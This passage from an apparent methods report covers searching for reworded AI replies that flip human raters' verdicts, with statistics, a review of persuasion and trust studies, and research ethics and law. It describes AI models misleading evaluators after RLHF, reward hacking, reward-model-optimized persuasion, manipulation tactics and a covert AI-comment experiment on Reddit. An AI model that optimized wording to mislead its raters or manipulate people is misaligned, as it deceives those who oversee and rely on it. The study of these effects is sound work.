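To observe an individual flip, testers must show both versions to the same person, who may remember their first verdict and want to look consistent. If half of the raters in the example repeated their first verdict for this reason, the flip rate would fall from 30% to 15% and the retest rate from 14% to 7%. The formula would then give 9% instead of 22%, so it underestimates the effect even when memory reduces both rates by the same proportion.

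Birnbaum puts other questions between the repeats, which works for gambles that all look alike. Advice about a twelve-year-old car is easier to remember, so testers might have to wait a week before repeating the question. But people's views can change over a long gap. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, cite evidence that people reverse more choices when blocks of questions are further apart in time. The testers should therefore measure the retest rate over the same gap as the flip rate.

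Showing each version to a separate group keeps raters' memory of one version from affecting their verdict on the other, and gives a clean estimate of the shift in acceptance. But as with the disease problem, it doesn't show which raters flipped or how many. Birnbaum and Wan make the same point about choice proportions in general.

Four randomly assigned groups can supply both kinds of evidence:

| Group | First session | A week later |
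|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version A | Version B |
| 2 | Version B | Version A |
| 3 | Version A | Version A |
| 4 | Version B | Version B |

Verdicts from the first session show the group shift unaffected by memory. Groups 1 and 2 then give the flip rate, and groups 3 and 4 give the retest rate. The corrected share of movers is probably a minimum, since some people will have remembered the reply.

### The winner's curse

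In the earlier example, all 32 versions had a true acceptance rate of 50%, but with 20 judgments each, the lowest observed rate averaged about 27%. The version the search selects will therefore look about 23 points worse than it is.

The size of this illusion depends on how many versions the testers try and how many people judge each one:

| Judgments per version | Best of 8 versions | Best of 32 | Best of 299 |
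|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 points | 23 points | 31 points |
| 100 | 7 points | 10 points | 14 points |
| 385 | 4 points | 5 points | 7 points |

An ordinary significance test does not protect against chance results if the testers apply it only to the winner. For a single version chosen in advance, five or fewer acceptances out of 20 is significantly below half at the usual 5% level. Among 32 ineffective versions, at least one will score that low about half the time.

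Real effects are distorted in the same way. If one version truly lowers acceptance by 10 points, it is most likely to win when its raters also happen to be harsh, so its score in the search will usually exaggerate the drop. Collecting more verdicts on the finalists reduces the problem, but any result used to pick the winner is still biased in its favour.

### The confirmation sample

A confirmation sample removes this bias because the new raters' verdicts had no influence on the selection. The testers should randomly assign these raters to the selected version or the original. The testers need new verdicts on the original too, because the new raters may be stricter or more lenient than the earlier ones.

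Before recruiting anyone, the testers should preregister the test, which means lodging a dated plan that they can't quietly alter. For the gearbox reply, the plan would specify:

- the exact text of the selected version;
- the predicted direction, here a fall in acceptance;
- the threshold for success, such as acceptance significantly below 50%;
- the number of raters and the rules for excluding any of them.

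Each entry removes a way to report noise as a finding. Testers who haven't committed to a version can try three finalists and report the best. If they leave the direction open, they can present an unexpected rise in acceptance as a success, and without a threshold they can call a five-point dip a flip. Adding raters until the result becomes significant has the same effect as stopping a search on a lucky batch. Testers who want a backup can commit to two versions if they require stronger evidence for each.

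### Using verdicts from the search itself

The search may have produced thousands of verdicts that the testers would like to use, but standard tests assume that the number of people who see each version doesn't depend on earlier results. An adaptive search breaks this assumption. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, give the example of two identical options. If one looks worse early on by chance, the algorithm stops choosing it and its poor score never recovers, while the other keeps collecting data. The gap between them then looks larger than it is. In one of their settings, a standard test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them about 11% of the time.

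In a search for rejections, the same process inflates the acceptance rates of versions that the algorithm drops. If the first raters happen to accept a version, the algorithm shows it to few others, so there are few later verdicts to correct its high rate. The testers therefore can't treat a high acceptance rate as proof that a discarded version was harmless.

The simplest valid approach is to analyze only the last batch. Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, show that this works no matter how the testers made their earlier choices, as long as they decided when to stop and what to estimate before the last batch began. They also prove that no method with the same guarantee can do better unless the testers restrict how they make those choices. The proof relies on batches large enough for averages to follow a bell curve, so it gives little assurance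 with 20 verdicts per version.

A confirmation sample is a last batch of this kind. The final round of sequential halving, with 320 judgments on each of two finalists, can also serve as one, but only if the testers name in advance the version whose acceptance they will report. If they instead pick the finalist that scores lower in that round, the reported acceptance is again subject to the winner's curse.

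Some information from earlier batches is usable if every decision depended only on differences between versions. Chen and Andrews show that the earlier data then contribute one more number, which makes the estimate more precise. Dropping the half of the versions with the fewest rejections meets this condition, but stopping when acceptance falls below 50% does not, because it depends on the overall level of acceptance.

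Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, compare other ways to use all of the data. Reweighting methods adjust how much each observation counts, but they require every option to keep some chance of selection at every step, and halving eliminates half of the versions in the first round. "Anytime-valid" methods allow any rule for choosing and stopping, but this generality often makes their intervals wide.

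Cho and colleagues instead rerun the experiment's own algorithm many times on simulated data, to learn what results it would produce if a given hypothesis were true. In their tests, which included data from a political survey experiment, this made intervals up to 50% narrower. Li and colleagues propose a similar correction that simulates the experiment as if all the options were equal. Both approaches require a precise description of how the algorithm chose. If a language model wrote new versions between rounds, the testers would also have to simulate the model's choices, so using a fresh sample would be much simpler.

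The first round needs no special treatment if the testers assigned its raters at random and in equal numbers. The testers can use its data for any comparison they planned beforehand, such as between versions that open with the failure figure and versions that don't.

### A shift is not a majority reversal

A confirmation sample might show convincingly that a version lowers acceptance without showing that most people reject it, as a group flip requires.

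A majority can be expensive to establish when the pool is nearly evenly divided. If 56% of all possible raters would reject the new version, the number of judgments needed to show that this exceeds half, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44}}{0.56 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 540$$

A one-sided test, which a preregistered direction allows, would need about 430. The number falls quickly as the majority grows:

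| True share rejecting the new version | Judgments needed to show a majority |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 56% | 540 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

Detecting the gearbox reply's fall from 70% to 45% takes 58 judgments per version, but showing that most people reject the new version takes 780 judgments on that version alone. A team that chooses its confirmation sample size to detect the shift will probably detect it without being able to tell whether most people reject the new version. It should then report a shift of about 25 points and leave open whether the majority reversed.

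Repeated answers from the same people can make a majority look more secure than it is. On one of the kidney pairs, Boerstler and colleagues recorded 52.9% of choices for one patient, but they caution that people changed their answers so often that this patient may not be the preferred choice. The hundreds of answers behind that figure came from only 52 people. Treating each person as a single observation gives a standard error of up to 7 points, far larger than the 2.9 points between the figure and an even split.

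Symmetric noise in individual verdicts doesn't create false majorities by itself. If 7.6% of answers are mistakes, a true 60% majority would appear as 58.5%, which is still a majority. Noise that favors one verdict can reverse a narrow majority, which is another reason to check whether raters' reversals are equally common in both directions.

### Testing many items

A team that searches 20 items will run 20 confirmation tests. If no version has an effect and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team will find one false flip on average. If the tests are also independent, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one. It doesn't need to correct again for the 32 versions tried on each item, because only one version per item reaches the confirmation sample.

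The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of a false positive by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each flip must be significant at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false flip at or below 5%, but detecting a fall from 50% to 40% then takes about 730 judgments per version instead of 385. Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power, because it relaxes the threshold a little each time a flip passes.

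The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is instead meant to keep the expected share of false results among the reported flips below a chosen level. It ranks the p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect) from smallest to largest. With 20 items and a level of 5%, it compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, and so on in equal steps. It then accepts every result up to the last one within its limit.

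Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. Bonferroni and Holm each accept two flips, while Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four. The stricter methods make sense if a single reported flip could lead a company to retrain its raters or withdraw a dataset. Benjamini-Hochberg is usually better for estimating how many items are vulnerable.

Whichever method the team uses, it should publish the confirmed shift for all 20 items. Averaging only the items that passed will overstate the typical effect, because items were more likely to pass if the new raters happened to be harsh on them.

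## How far changed wording has moved human judgments in experiments

Changing the wording moved people's choices by 26 and 50 percentage points in two of Tversky and Kahneman's classic problems, but they wrote those problems to show the effect. Recent experiments with AI-written text have mostly found smaller shifts.

Testers who want to apply such an experiment to a search for flips need to know whether it kept the content fixed and whether anyone optimized the text against people's responses. An experiment that did both would closely resemble the search.

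### Reworded claims and false descriptions

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* reports a fixed test on people that used factual claims from the FrameRef dataset. A language model rewrote each claim in five ways: by citing an unnamed authority, asserting wide agreement, adding emotional language, adding sensational language, or linking the claim to prestige. Half of the 40 claims were false. The 120 participants said whether each claim was accurate, without looking anything up, and rated how familiar they were with the topic.

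They tended to believe what they read, accepting 55% of the false claims and 70% of the true ones. Acceptance of false claims varied across the six versions by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.038). The variation for true claims wasn't significant (p = 0.23).

Acceptance rates varied little among the six kinds of version, even on the false claims. Each kind received 200 judgments on those claims, and the test result implies that the rates typically lay about 5 percentage points from their average, compared with about 3 expected by chance alone. The evidence for a difference is also weak, because a Bonferroni correction for the two tests would require a p-value below 0.025.

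The differences were larger among people who said they knew the topic well. They accepted 66% of false claims in the original wording, 78% in the emotional wording and 73% in the prestige wording. But the researchers compared each figure with 50%, not with the figure for the original wording. The p-value for the original wording implies that these people judged it only 50 to 60 times. If they judged the emotional wording about as often, the 12-point gap between the two has a standard error of 8 or 9 points and could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no framing effect among people who didn't know the topic.

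Some of the effect may also come from added content. A careful rater could treat an authority's backing or wide agreement as evidence. One emotional version calls Stevie Ray Vaughan a "legendary blues guitarist", which gives new information to anyone who hasn't heard of him. The model that checked the versions had instructions to allow extra information as long as the claim still answered the same yes-or-no question. The rules suggested for the gearbox reply would exclude all of these additions.

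If typical shifts are around 5 percentage points, searches will need many judgments. Detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 judgments per version, four times as many as detecting a fall to 40%. Individual claims may have shifted much further than the average, but ten judgments per version are too few to identify which ones.

People's ratings also depend on what they are told about the source. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to work with a chatbot on three tasks: producing an image that matched a target, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Each person first saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. A third of participants saw a description of the model they were about to use, and the rest saw a description of a stronger or weaker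 one.

Before using the chatbot, people who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one (p = 0.0009). On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96 (p = 0.029). People have good reason to expect more from a model with better scores, so these differences are not irrational.

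A gap that persisted after people had tried the chatbot would be more worrying. The researchers report that the gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. They tested the significance of the gap before use and of the change during use, but not of the gap that remained. The groups also used different mixes of models, because nobody can oversell the best model in a range or undersell the worst. People who had read an inflated description were therefore using weaker models on average, which probably made the final gap smaller than if everyone had used the same model.

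The false descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work (standardized coefficient 0.14, p = 0.28), but quality rose with the model's true strength (0.44, p < 0.001). An AI judge scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, though about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

A false description adds information, so it is not a change of presentation. But the result gives testers a reason to keep model names out of the items, or at least to show every rater the same name.

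### Explanations written to win trust

A writer can design a text to be convincing without measuring its effect on anyone. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a language model wrote explanations for answers to exam-style questions, following recipes that combined a kind of reasoning, a kind of evidence, a tone and a visual format, with 126 possible combinations. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and its explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

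Among ratings that people said they based on the explanation, about 65% of the total, trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59, p = 0.25). This comparison leaves out many of the cases in which the explanation failed to convince, because someone who recognized a wrong answer would often have cited their own knowledge instead. When people relied on their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers.

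The effect also depended on the question:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points (p = 0.009). People seem easiest to mislead when they can't check the answer themselves, which suggests testers will find more flips on items outside the raters' expertise.

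None of these comparisons isolates presentation, because an explanation of a wrong answer has to make a different case from an explanation of the right one. Comparing recipes comes closer to doing so, since they are different ways of defending an answer. Citations and statistics generally raised trust, and flattery and emotional appeals usually did worse than a neutral tone. Tone is the part of a recipe most like presentation, but the model wrote each explanation separately and may have changed the facts along with the tone.

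Raters trusted wrong answers under the best recipe 0.91 points more than right answers with correct explanations. The winner's curse has probably inflated that figure, because there were 126 recipes and only about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each.

Fan and colleagues had an AI judge score each explanation for trustworthiness and, after a manual review, dropped the lowest-scoring ones. This made the explanations participants saw somewhat more convincing than the recipes alone would have produced, though the researchers did not optimize them against people's responses.

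### Text optimized to change opinions

The largest experiments on optimized text are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults how much they agreed with political statements, on a 100-point scale, before and after talking to a chatbot. In most conditions the chatbot tried to move them towards a set position. The effect is the difference in final opinion between the people it tried to persuade and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

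The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In later experiments, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. The reward model thus served as a surrogate rater during the search, and the selected replies were tested on new people, but the content of the replies could vary along with their wording.

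They also tried fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples here were about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

| Method | Models | Extra change in opinion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies | Two Llama models | 2.32 points | < 0.001 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | Two Llama models | 0.26 points | 0.23 |
| Reward model picks replies | Developers' own chatbots, second experiment | −0.08 points | 0.86 |
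| Reward model picks replies | Developers' own chatbots, third experiment | 0.80 points | < 0.001 |

Using a reward model to pick replies raised the smaller Llama model's total effect from about 6 points to about 9. For the developers' chatbots, the gain was 0.63 points across two experiments combined (p = 0.003). The researchers suggest that these chatbots write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. If so, a search that keeps content fixed may have the same difficulty, because its candidates will differ even less.

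The reward model also increased the number of checkable claims in the Llama chatbots' conversations by 1.15 on average and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Across the study, telling chatbots to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, while telling them to reframe the issue in moral terms worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive.

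Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 additional claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest might come from better wording, better-chosen facts or something else that the reward model had learned to score highly. The study can't separate these, but presentation may have had a real effect.

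A smaller experiment had nearly the opposite result on training methods. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* by Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), 835 people in the US read short texts on ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each one. Each person's texts came from one of five sources, three of which were versions of the same small Llama model at successive stages of training. All the models tailored their arguments to the reader's profile.

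| Source of the texts | Participants | Mean change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy theories | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasion fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimization as well | 176 | 0.185 |

The conspiracy training was meant to stop the model from refusing requests to be persuasive. Persuasion fine-tuning then increased the change in attitude by 0.076 (p = 0.006). After fine-tuning, the model's text changed attitudes by 0.122 more than neutral text did (95% interval about 0.08 to 0.17), which is a little over half a standard deviation of the differences between people.

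Preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two example texts, added only 0.007 (p = 0.81). The 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful gain.

This null result matters more for a search than the success of fine-tuning does, because only preference optimization used ratings of how far each argument had moved its readers. It trained the model on pairs in which one argument had clearly moved people more than the other, while fine-tuning taught the model to imitate arguments from an existing dataset. So the rise to 0.178 did not come from optimizing against people's responses. The researchers suggest that preference optimization made no detectable difference because fine-tuning on the same dataset may already have taught the model most of what it could learn there.

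The two studies fine-tuned different models on different examples, so their fine-tuning results don't necessarily conflict. Their results for general-purpose chatbots are harder to reconcile. Dalmiere and colleagues found that GPT-4's texts moved people no more than neutral ones, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that a single 200-word message from the related model GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points. The UK study was far larger and, unlike Dalmiere and colleagues' study, was preregistered.

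Their experiment suggests that how easy flips are to find might depend on the topic and on people's initial agreement. The average change was 0.22 on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico but 0.02 on whether social networks make people stupid, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about social networks. The advantage of persuasion fine-tuning over conspiracy training alone was also much larger among people who started with low agreement (0.146) than high agreement (0.019).

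When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect that talking to GPT-4o had on their opinions remained. Even a brief effect can matter, though, because a rater's verdict enters the training data straight away.

### Training on raters' approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on raters' verdicts, also optimizes text to win people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether this makes wrong answers more convincing.

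Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

| Task | Reward used in training | Before | After | Rise |
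|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of careful human judgments on the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Questions | Model of Arena visitors' votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. Comparing each evaluator's overall error rate before and after training gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The weakest result, 0.049, is for the programs, which had only ten evaluators.

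These results are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

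The models the evaluators judged came from faulty training, so the rises of 24.1 and 18.3 points are not good estimates of what ordinary RLHF does, though the evaluators may well have accepted as many wrong answers as the table shows. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) separately measured how often people made poor decisions after using an AI assistant. It reports that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, became more harmful after RLHF, while vague "weasel words" became less misleading.

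The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues would not measure the effect of presentation alone even if it were flawless, because training also changed the content of the models' answers. The trained models invented statistics, picked helpful quotations out of the passage and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs are a slightly closer parallel, because two programs can do exactly the same thing and still differ in how easy they are to read. After training, the incorrect programs were more tangled and harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely more on running a few simple tests, but these programs also differed in what they did.

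### The missing combination

The table sorts the six main experiments by the two questions.

| Experiment | Was the content fixed? | Was the text optimized against people's responses? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* | Mostly, though some versions add a source or a claim of agreement | No | Acceptance of false claims varied by about 5 points around the average |
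| Morabito and colleagues | No, the description of the model changed | No | 0.67-point gap in perceived intelligence before use, on a seven-point scale |
| Fan and colleagues | No | No | Trust only 0.37 points lower for wrong answers, on a seven-point scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No | Yes, through a reward model | 2.32 extra points on a 100-point scale for Llama models, 0.63 for developers' chatbots |
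| Dalmiere and colleagues | No | Only in the last stage | 0.007 extra from that stage, not significant |
| Wen and colleagues | No | Indirectly, through reward models and simple tests | Rises of 18 to 24 points in false acceptances, from faulty training |

None of these experiments kept the content fixed while optimizing the text against people's responses, and no published experiment on text appears to have done so. Dezfouli and colleagues came closest by reordering symbols, but the symbols had no meaning to preserve.

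The political results don't justify expecting a search to move verdicts by two or three points. A chatbot that is free to choose its content can offer new reasons, and people who change their minds in response may be judging well. The political experiments also compare people who heard an argument with people who heard none, whereas a search for flips compares two versions of the same argument.

The results don't set an upper limit on presentation effects either. The most persuasive possible free text must be at least as persuasive as the best version with fixed content, because every fixed-content version is also a possible free text. But a real search tests only a few candidates. If adding facts brings quick gains, the search may concentrate on such additions and miss an order or wording that works better.

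An average change in opinion also doesn't show how many people changed sides. If agreement rises by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale, everyone might have moved by about two points, in which case hardly anyone would have crossed the midpoint. Or one person in 20 might have moved by 46 points, and many of those people would have changed sides.

To separate the effects of content and presentation, researchers could take an original reply and a more persuasive one found by an unrestricted search, then write two mixed versions. One would give the original's facts in the persuasive reply's order and style, and the other would give the persuasive reply's facts in the original's order and style. Fresh raters would each judge one of the four replies. If the mixed version with the original's facts moved verdicts away from the original's, presentation would be the likely cause. If only the two replies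 with new facts did so, the search would have found a better argument.

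## Ethical limits on trying to change participants' verdicts

In an ordinary framing experiment, the researchers write both wordings in advance, so an ethics board can read everything participants will see. The board can't do this for an adaptive search, because the algorithm keeps the texts that shift verdicts and a language model writes more like them. By the third round, raters may be reading texts that nobody foresaw when the board approved the study.

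The algorithm also sends the most raters to the versions with the largest effects, so if the winning version works by upsetting people, it will upset many of them. In the earlier plan for halving 32 versions, 20 people see a version that fails in the first round, while 620 see the winner before the confirmation sample begins.

Changing a participant's verdict on a reply about a gearbox carries little risk, but the risk is greater for moral cases and political arguments, because participants may leave the study with an opinion that the search produced.

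### Before anyone sees a version

A board can approve the limits of the search instead of the texts, which don't exist yet. The testers would submit the items, the rules on content and a list of forbidden tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight tactics that could make up this list: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

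Most of these tactics need new content, so the rules for fixed content already exclude them. Fear is harder to exclude because a version of a moral case can frighten readers just by opening with its most gruesome fact, so the board also needs to limit topics. It might rule out suicide, sexual violence and current elections, or allow them only with extra protection.

Someone outside the team should then read every new version before any rater does. Checking a random sample isn't enough, because a search tends to find the rare versions that a sample could miss. The panel that compares versions with the original could also do this check if it were asked whether each text could distress or pressure a reader. The surrogate plan described earlier showed people two lists of 29 candidates. At two minutes per candidate, one reader would need just under two hours for all 58.

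### Consent and stopping rules

The consent form should tell raters that some wording may be meant to influence them. It could explain that a computer program chose the wording of some items because that wording changed other people's answers, and that raters will see the alternative wordings at the end. The form doesn't have to identify those items.

A warning like this will probably weaken some effects, because people discount frames from speakers they distrust. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), which proposes searching for manipulation techniques in order to defend against them, instead suggests that the people who oversee AI systems would ideally judge test statements in their normal work without realising that the chance of deception was higher. That would give more realistic results, but people who don't know about a test can't agree to it. A compromise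 is to ask raters once whether they accept occasional test items over the next month, then mix a few into their ordinary work without telling them when.

A search also needs rules for stopping early if it harms people. Complaints about a single version are a poor warning. If one reader in 100 would report a version as upsetting, there is only an 18% chance that any of its first 20 readers will report it. It would be safer to pause after one serious complaint and to add up milder ones across all versions that share a feature, such as opening with an injury.

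The testers should also consider stopping at the first version that meets their threshold for a flip, even if a stronger one may exist. They would learn less about the worst case, but fewer people would see the versions, and the text they had to keep safe would be less powerful.

### Debriefing and lasting effects

At the end of the study, researchers should show each rater the other version beside the one they judged and explain what changed. This matters most when each rater judges only one version, because they have no other way to discover that the wording may have affected them. Researchers should also explain that the search chose the version for its effect on many people, so that nobody feels singled out as gullible.

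Raters who get the full explanation while the search is still running might warn others on worker forums. The testers could delay it for a few days, since five rounds of 640 people take between 35 and 65 hours at the recruitment pace assumed earlier.

Raters who dislike what they learn about the study should be able to withdraw their verdicts. The consent form should explain that first-round verdicts can be only partly withdrawn, because they have already influenced which versions the search kept. Verdicts in the confirmation sample are easy to remove, but the result will be biased if people who feel tricked withdraw more often, so the testers should report how many withdrew from each group.

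Debriefing may not undo the effect. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, part of the change in opinion remained after a month. Because versions were randomly assigned, testers can check for a lasting effect by contacting the confirmation sample again a few weeks later. Suppose a version lowered acceptance from 70% to 45% and 40% of this effect persists, leaving a gap of 10 points. Detecting that gap would take about 350 people per version, compared with 58 for the original shift. This follow-up would be excessive for the gearbox reply, but testers should budget for it when the item is moral or political. If a gap remains, they should send participants a fuller correction.

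### American rules on deception and mild interventions

The main American rules, known as the Common Rule, are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*. They cover research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so they often don't apply to a company that tests raters with its own money. They also define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", so a company that only wants to check its own raters may not be doing research, even if it uses the same procedure as a university.

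Where the rules do apply, a search might qualify for an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". The participants must be adults who agree in advance, and the study must meet conditions on privacy. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a harmful lasting effect, and the researchers must have no reason to expect participants to find it offensive or embarrassing. If the study misleads people about its nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if they agreed beforehand to be misled or kept unaware. The consent form described above would probably meet that condition.

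In *Attachment B* (2017), on the Department of Health and Human Services website, a federal advisory committee explains how it reads the exemption. In one example, which is close to a framing experiment, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey, learn that they will get some details only afterwards, and are randomly assigned to see a suggested service charge or none. The committee considers this study exempt. It does not exempt a study using a simulated dating app in which a member of the research team turns down every student, even though the students know that the researchers are withholding something. The committee expects many of the students to feel ashamed, possibly during the debriefing as well.

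The committee also interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, although data collection can continue for longer. A search in which each rater sees one version would fit this definition. The design suggested earlier for measuring individual flips probably wouldn't, because it shows people version A and then version B a week later, and the second version is another intervention.

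Research not covered by the exemption needs a board's approval, and researchers must get any change approved before they make it, except to remove an immediate danger. If the approved plan were a list of texts, every new batch would count as a change, but if it defined the permitted versions and the checks on them, new texts within those limits arguably would not. The regulation doesn't address texts that a program writes during a study, so the testers should agree with the board at the start on whether these count as changes.

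The board can also approve a consent process that leaves out some information, but only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the omission, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code, in force since 2017, is stricter in one way. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible without deception. They may never deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. A revision of the code was still in draft, according to the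 APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a list of conference sessions for August 2026.

Universities add their own requirements. The Brigham Young University IRB's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* requires the lead researcher to show that alternatives are inadequate and to respond appropriately if participants become distressed. For a flip search, the obvious alternative is the general warning, so testers who want to hide the test completely would have to explain why they can't answer their question with participants who have been warned.

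### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques if these distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually.

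The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's ban on harmful manipulation doesn't require intent, so testers couldn't defend a harmful search by arguing that the algorithm had selected the tactic. Changing a participant's verdict on somebody else's gearbox falls far short of significant harm, but a search on medical advice that participants might follow could cause it.

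*Recital 25* of the EU AI Act also describes two exclusions for research. One covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the other covers work on products before their release. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the second exclusion does not cover real-world testing.

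A university that builds its own search program for a study would probably be exempt from the EU AI Act, as would a company that runs tests on contractors before releasing a product. A company that tests versions on users of its live chatbot would not be exempt. The exemption is less clear when a university uses a commercial chatbot to write the versions, since that chatbot wasn't developed solely for research. Even exempt work must follow recognised ethical and professional standards, according to the Act.

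In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material to the same article. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The ban on manipulation has no matching exception, so people who test for manipulation have to rely on the general research exemption or on the absence of significant harm.

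### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had run a covert experiment there. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI. Some of the accounts claimed personal experience, including one that posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used a language model to guess the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

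The forum's users had invited arguments, but they hadn't agreed to an experiment, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, and that the subject was too important not to study. They also argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic.

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the committee saw a plan to use arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

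The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the committee promised stricter reviews and more contact with online communities before future studies. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers eventually agreed not to publish their results, so the experiment on the forum's users added almost nothing to the scientific record.

Reading each comment was not enough, because the readers belonged to the team and apparently didn't consider an invented rape victim harmful. The experiment also would not have qualified for the US exemption for mild interventions, which HHS limits to people who knowingly take part. HHS excludes even a study that films pedestrians while varying the timing of a crossing signal, unless the pedestrians agree in advance.

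### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a similar question with people who knew they were in a study. They recruited 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India through crowd-working platforms and tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave it again.

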